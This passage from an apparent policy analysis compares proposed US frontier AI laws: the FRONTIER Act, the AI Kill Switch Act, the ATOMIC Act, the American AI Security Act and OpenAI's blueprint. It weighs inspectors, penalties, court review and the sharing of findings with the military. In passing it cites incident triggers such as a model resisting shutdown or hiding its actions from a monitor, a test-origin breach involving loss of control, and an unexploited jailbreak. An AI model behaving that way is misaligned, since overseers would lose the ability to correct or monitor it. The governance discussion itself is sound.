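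*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Joint development is another alternative, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines the version its author considers most desirable.

Government integration, even short of a national project, could make AI development harder to inspect. Katzke and Futerman cite research finding that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military and civilian uses apart and can look at one without seeing too much of the other. If an army runs its operations from the same data centres that train frontier models, an inspector who checks the training may learn military secrets, so the army will want to keep the inspector out. Katzke and Futerman suggest housing the largest training systems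 separately from the computers that run AI for the military.

### Costs that better procedures would not remove

A government could publish all its standards for AI, give reasons for its decisions and obey the courts, but still rely on frontier models for intelligence and war. Companies would have much less to fear from disagreeing with such a government, because most selective punishment happens when officials have discretion without accountability. The government could also publish many of the test results that officials now withhold, though some would have to stay secret because they concerned real operations.

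Even with fair procedures, the NSA would be testing a tool that it wanted. Beijing would still see a military programme, and might be more alarmed if the rules openly described one. A leader would still command systems that could replace many people who might refuse an order. Fair procedures can only limit these risks, because they come from integration itself. Even without integration, a civilian regulator that has no use for AI models can punish its critics if nobody reviews its decisions.

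Private control of AI would not be safe even if the government stayed away. The attack on Hugging Face began in a company's own test, which no official had requested. Competition gives developers a reason to cut testing short, and their leaders answer mainly to investors. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Tooze points out that scientists, soldiers and officials ran the Manhattan Project, whereas the main figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. But nationalizing the companies now would give their models to the administration that took Fable 5 away from its users without publishing its evidence. A national project run through contractors could leave the same businessmen in charge, with public money and fewer competitors.

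## Rules designed to keep companies independent of government strategy

Legislators can write safety rules to make it harder for a regulator to draw a company into military work. Each safeguard protects the company's independence on one or two of the five questions, which concern a model's uses, its release, its customers, disclosure and dissent. The bills before Congress include only some of these safeguards, and every safeguard has weaknesses.

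### A civilian regulator with published thresholds

The simplest way to keep companies independent is to assign their regulation to an agency that doesn't buy models for military use. This mainly protects the developer's decisions about release, because an official who has no use for a model gains little by delaying it. The most complete American attempt is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license private inspectors.

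Commerce is a civilian department, but it also does strategic work, such as administering the export controls it used against Fable 5. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue emergency orders over that official's objections. A separate commission whose members serve fixed terms would be more independent of the government's strategy, although Trump's 2025 order to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that a President can influence even a commission.

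Published thresholds protect release decisions too, because they tell a company in advance which duties it will have. The FRONTIER Act has three levels:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, register with Commerce and hire an auditor every year.
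- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years must also submit to continuous assessment by a licensed inspector.

Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model cheaply, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The standard for the top level is also loose. An inspector would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill doesn't limit which benefits count. An official who oversees the inspectors could argue that a lead over China is a benefit, which would bring a strategic aim into a published safety standard.

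### Private inspectors

Private inspectors keep officials out of a developer's daily work and limit what the state learns about it. The FRONTIER Act calls its licensed inspectors "independent verification organizations". They would see a developer's unredacted records and report at least every six months. They would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not ask for changes first. An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. However, Commerce could ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it, so the inspector would offer only weak protection against the state learning the company's secrets.

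The developer would also choose and pay its inspector. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares such arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The bill partly addresses this objection by requiring Commerce to write rules on conflicts of interest. Commerce would also have to revoke an inspector's licence if models the inspector had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored the inspector's warning about the problem.

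But the bill also makes inspectors almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main thing a careless inspector could lose is its licence. Because so few developers would reach the top level, an inspector that angered one of them might lose much of its income.

### An industry body with secrets to keep

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government regulator. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg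 reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

Such a body would put some distance between ministers and release decisions, and it could pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. Nguyen and colleagues think the form could work, but they point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body would soon produce such information, and because it would see every developer's models before release, it would become a prime target for spies.

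Nguyen and Tabassi expect that a body working too closely with the intelligence agencies would become their subsidiary without their legal safeguards. They also expect that if it stays too far away, nobody will examine the capabilities that matter most for security, and the United States might first learn of them from an adversary. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at NIST, so between them they have experience in both intelligence and civilian standards work.

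As a remedy, they propose that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Independent research institutions would run the evaluations. A small security-cleared group in the intelligence community would supply information about threats but would not write the tests. Results would be divided into three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of capabilities. They want the tiers defined at the start because undefined national security designations tend to expand.

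The tiers are a good idea, but much depends on who decides which findings go in the classified tier. If the intelligence agencies decide, they can still withhold most of the results from the public. The comparison with finance is also flawed because FINRA can discipline one broker among thousands without endangering its budget, whereas a similar body for AI might have five important members, any of which could threaten to stop funding it.

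### Evaluators who stay in the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei included such evaluators in the principles for a federal law that he set out on 30 November. Embedded evaluators can see what a periodic audit misses, such as how the company uses a model it hasn't released. They also let the public check a company's claims without the company having to give its documents to an agency.

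Evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff may come to share their outlook, and the developer can hinder their work by restricting access. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside testers now get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They propose putting access and funding in the same multi-year agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The evaluator's employer also matters, because an evaluator who works for a security agency closely resembles the government liaison that Cheng and Katzke list among the powers of soft nationalization.

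### Limits on sharing and bargaining

A law could bar a safety regulator from sharing what it learns with the armed forces or intelligence agencies, except for purposes like stopping an attack or protecting a model from theft. This would protect the rules on what a company must tell the state, because telling the regulator would no longer mean telling agencies that might be the company's customers.

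The FRONTIER Act comes close to such a rule. It would limit access to incident reports and developers' reports on catastrophic risk to "personnel with a specific need to know". But it doesn't require these personnel to work for Commerce, and an NSA officer could plausibly claim a need. By contrast, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would have CAISI use assessors' findings to coordinate with national security agencies on what AI progress means.

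American law already places a strict limit of this kind on census answers, which the Census Bureau may use only for statistics. But Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and the Bureau then gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. Limits on sharing are least secure in an emergency, when the military would most want the information.

A related rule would ban officials from using a licence or approval to obtain contract terms. It would protect the developer's decisions about permitted uses from the bargaining described in premise 5 of the six-premise argument. Land law offers a model. Since 1987, the Supreme Court has required conditions on a building permit to be connected to the harm the permit system is meant to prevent. By the same logic, a regulator could require a developer to fix a safeguard but could not require it to supply a model to the Air Force.

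Such a ban would be hard to enforce, since an official can make the request without writing it down, and a nervous company may offer what the official wants before anyone asks. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban, but it would make some bargains harder. An emergency order under the Act would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Lutnick's letter ending the Fable 5 controls did not include criteria for reimposing them.

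The best time for a bargain would be before a provisional order, when the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. This procedure is fair, but it would also be a private negotiation under threat, and if the negotiation succeeded, there would be no order to publish.

### What a court could stop

Court review mainly protects dissent, because a company that can win in court has less to fear from saying no to the government. The FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) both provide for court review, but it is slow under the FRONTIER Act and comes after the fact under the AI Kill Switch Act.

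Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days, during which no court could review it except on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask Commerce for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Only a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable, could go before a federal court in Washington. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any court reviewed it.

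Secret evidence often weakens court review in security cases, because a company can't answer a claim it hasn't seen. The FRONTIER Act is generous to developers on this point. It would require the Secretary to give the company all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified material. The company would probably need lawyers and engineers with security clearances. Officials might also leave their best evidence out of the order to avoid disclosing it.

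Before making a final finding, the Secretary would also have to apply any relevant testing methods that Commerce had published. Oddly, a Secretary who published none would have more freedom.

The bill's most valuable protection may be its exclusivity clause. The clause would bar federal officials, including the President, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that broke this rule. The clause answers the objection that a new statute would leave the old discretionary powers in place, and it would make it much harder to repeat the Fable 5 order under export law.

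However, an official could get around the clause by giving a different ground, such as foreign espionage or an unreliable supplier. The clause would not have stopped the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which rested on distrust of a supplier. Neither bill forbids officials from punishing a developer for criticizing them, so a company would have to rely on the First Amendment. Two courts have already disagreed about how that applied to Anthropic.

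### The federal proposals compared

Two other bills would give the testing to security agencies. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one of them, the American AI Security Act, on 18 September. It includes an NSA review before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

The ATOMIC Act, from Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, covers only nuclear risks. According to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), the bill was introduced on 27 July and would put the National Nuclear Security Administration in charge. The agency would set up a programme to test models in the Energy Department's laboratories. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used very large amounts of computing.

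| Proposal | Who decides | On what standard | Penalty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, with licensed private inspectors | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; emergency orders need an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million for defying an emergency order, with prison for wilful defiance | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court in Washington |
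| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A listed incident must have occurred | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Petition to the department within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA tests, under Commerce regulations | Usefulness for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons | None reported | None reported |
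| ATOMIC Act | Energy Department laboratories test | Nuclear risks | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests, the developer decides on release | Severe risks, including self-improvement | "Enforceable consequences", without amounts | No release decision to appeal |

The Kill Switch Act has the narrower trigger of the two bills with emergency powers. Homeland Security could act only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A jailbreak that nobody has exploited, like the one reported for Fable 5, does not seem to qualify. But the bill has no exclusivity clause, so Commerce could still issue an export order.

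The Act would also let the Department of Homeland Security revise each year which companies and systems the Act covers. One factor would be whether a company's work could advance AI capabilities in national security, so the department could change the Act's published threshold for strategic reasons.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the Hugging Face breach began in a test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered that breach, because the act applies to internal use and treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident.

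The ATOMIC Act may be less alarming than it looks, because the agency it assigns the work to already builds nuclear weapons and gains little from a model that can explain the subject to an amateur. The NSA has a much stronger interest in a model that can break into networks. An aide to Maloy told KSL that the bill is about research and puts no guardrails on AI.

The bill's most awkward provision for company independence counts a model's generation of "born secret" nuclear data as an "AI nuclear incident". If a developer found its own model producing such data, secrecy rules might prevent it from publishing the finding.

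Amodei's principles go further than the other proposals on when a developer may train, because they include speed limits. Developers could still be independent under a published limit that bound all of them. But a speed limit would be the hardest of the proposed rules to keep free of government strategy, because someone would have to decide how fast is too fast, and an administration would want to know what China was doing before it decided.

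None of the four bills is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its commerce and science committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). The Kill Switch Act has been in the Homeland Security Committee since the same day, and Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act will probably change first. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that this version also adds audits of AI's role in improving itself, and that Obernolte had not agreed to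 the changes. In early December, AP reported that Congress still had no consensus on the main elements of a law.

The argument over state law affects companies' independence because, if a federal statute displaces the states, a developer's only regulator will belong to the same government as the Pentagon. The FRONTIER Act partly offsets this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue for penalties. California could then sue a company with useful military contracts even if the administration went easy on it.

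### What the developers would gain

Each developer's proposal suits its own business. OpenAI's blueprint would make federal testing mandatory for the most capable models, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint would also override state laws on frontier safety and bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation. That last rule would protect the government from unsafe products, but it would also favor companies that can afford evaluations over competitors that can't.

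Google DeepMind's chief executive favours an industry-funded body. Anthropic spends heavily on safety and presents itself as the careful developer, so it would benefit from a law that imposed similar costs on its competitors. A general limit on the pace of development might also preserve the leading companies' positions.

These interests are a reason to examine the details, but they don't show that the proposals are bad. OpenAI has a commercial motive for denying CAISI a veto, but the lack of a veto also removes the regulator's best means of extracting favours. The drawback is that the public would have to rely on publicity to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI would require developers to disclose the findings and explain how they responded, which would help, but a company under pressure from competitors might accept the embarrassment and release the model anyway.

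### The price of saying no

The penalties are small compared with a large developer's revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion. At $65 billion a year, a company takes in about $178 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order is about 11% of that daily revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million is less than 6%.

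Suppose the order covers a model that brings in a third of the company's revenue, or about $59 million a day. If customers don't switch to the company's other models, obeying the order for 18 days costs almost $1.1 billion in sales, while defying it costs at most $360 million in fines. Ignoring the computing costs the company would save by shutting the model down, defiance is cheaper whenever the model earns more than about 11% of total revenue.

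The same fine would be severe for a small company. A developer that just meets the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so a single day of defiance could cost it two weeks' revenue. Europe avoids this problem by tying fines to revenue. Its maximum fine of 3% would be about $1.95 billion for the larger company, equal to about 97 days of the American penalty.

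A large developer would be unlikely to defy the order and just pay the fine. The Kill Switch Act would let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the order. The FRONTIER Act would require the court to enforce it on proof of a violation, and anyone who wilfully defied the order could face up to ten years in prison.

An order that removes a product from sale threatens a company's independence more than a fine does. Homeland Security could impose a fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and only up to a limit that Congress had set. The Fable 5 order immediately stopped Anthropic's sales of the model, with no hearing first and no limit on the total loss. The threat of such an order gives an official far more bargaining power than a fine of $20 million a day, even if the official never carries it out.

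The emergency orders in both bills would also take products off the market immediately. On the figures above, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasting the full 45 days would cost the company about $2.7 billion in sales. The written grounds for the order and the criteria for lifting it therefore matter more to the company than the size of the fine.

### A discovery that the military would want

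A regulator testing an unreleased model for dangers to the public might find that the model can disable a rival state's air defences by attacking the software that runs them, and that no other model comes close. This capability would be a decisive military advantage. How the rules are designed determines what the regulator may tell the defence ministry about it.

Under the American AI Security Act, the tester would be the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Only an explicit rule inside the department could keep the NSA's findings from the people who plan operations.

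Under the FRONTIER Act, a private inspector might learn of it first and report it to the Under Secretary, and nothing in the bill would prevent the Under Secretary from telling the Pentagon. State attorneys general who had asked for the inspectors' reports would seem entitled to this one too. Federal officials would not want such an important military secret shared with 50 state governments, so this provision, which spreads information the most widely, would give them a strong reason to classify it quickly.

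The Kill Switch Act would not require a report, because its definition of an incident excludes structured tests. If the model did the same thing outside a test, Homeland Security would have to consult the Director of National Intelligence before acting. The ATOMIC Act's testers would be looking for nuclear dangers and might miss the ability.

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with national security agencies, so the ministry would probably hear about it. The developer would also have to publish the evaluation's findings, but a finding like this would probably be redacted. Under the tiers that Nguyen and colleagues propose, the public would see a rating and the details would go into the classified tier. An embedded evaluator of the kind Amodei wants might be the first person outside the company to know, and what happened next would depend on whom the evaluator reports to.

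A complete ban on telling the ministry would be hard to defend, because a rival might be months away from the same ability and the armed forces would need to protect their own systems against it. A narrower rule could let the regulator warn that such an attack is now possible and help repair the systems at risk, but forbid it from handing over the model, the attack method or the company's technical records. If the ministry then wanted the model, it would have to ask the developer as a customer.

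Even with that rule, the ministry would have strong reason not to accept the developer's refusal once it knew that no other company had the model. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause limits orders that restrict a model, but not orders to supply one. The government could still use the Defense Production Act and the supply chain law that the D.C. Circuit has read broadly. To protect the developer's refusal, Congress would have to limit those powers too, and none of the proposals in the table is known to do so.
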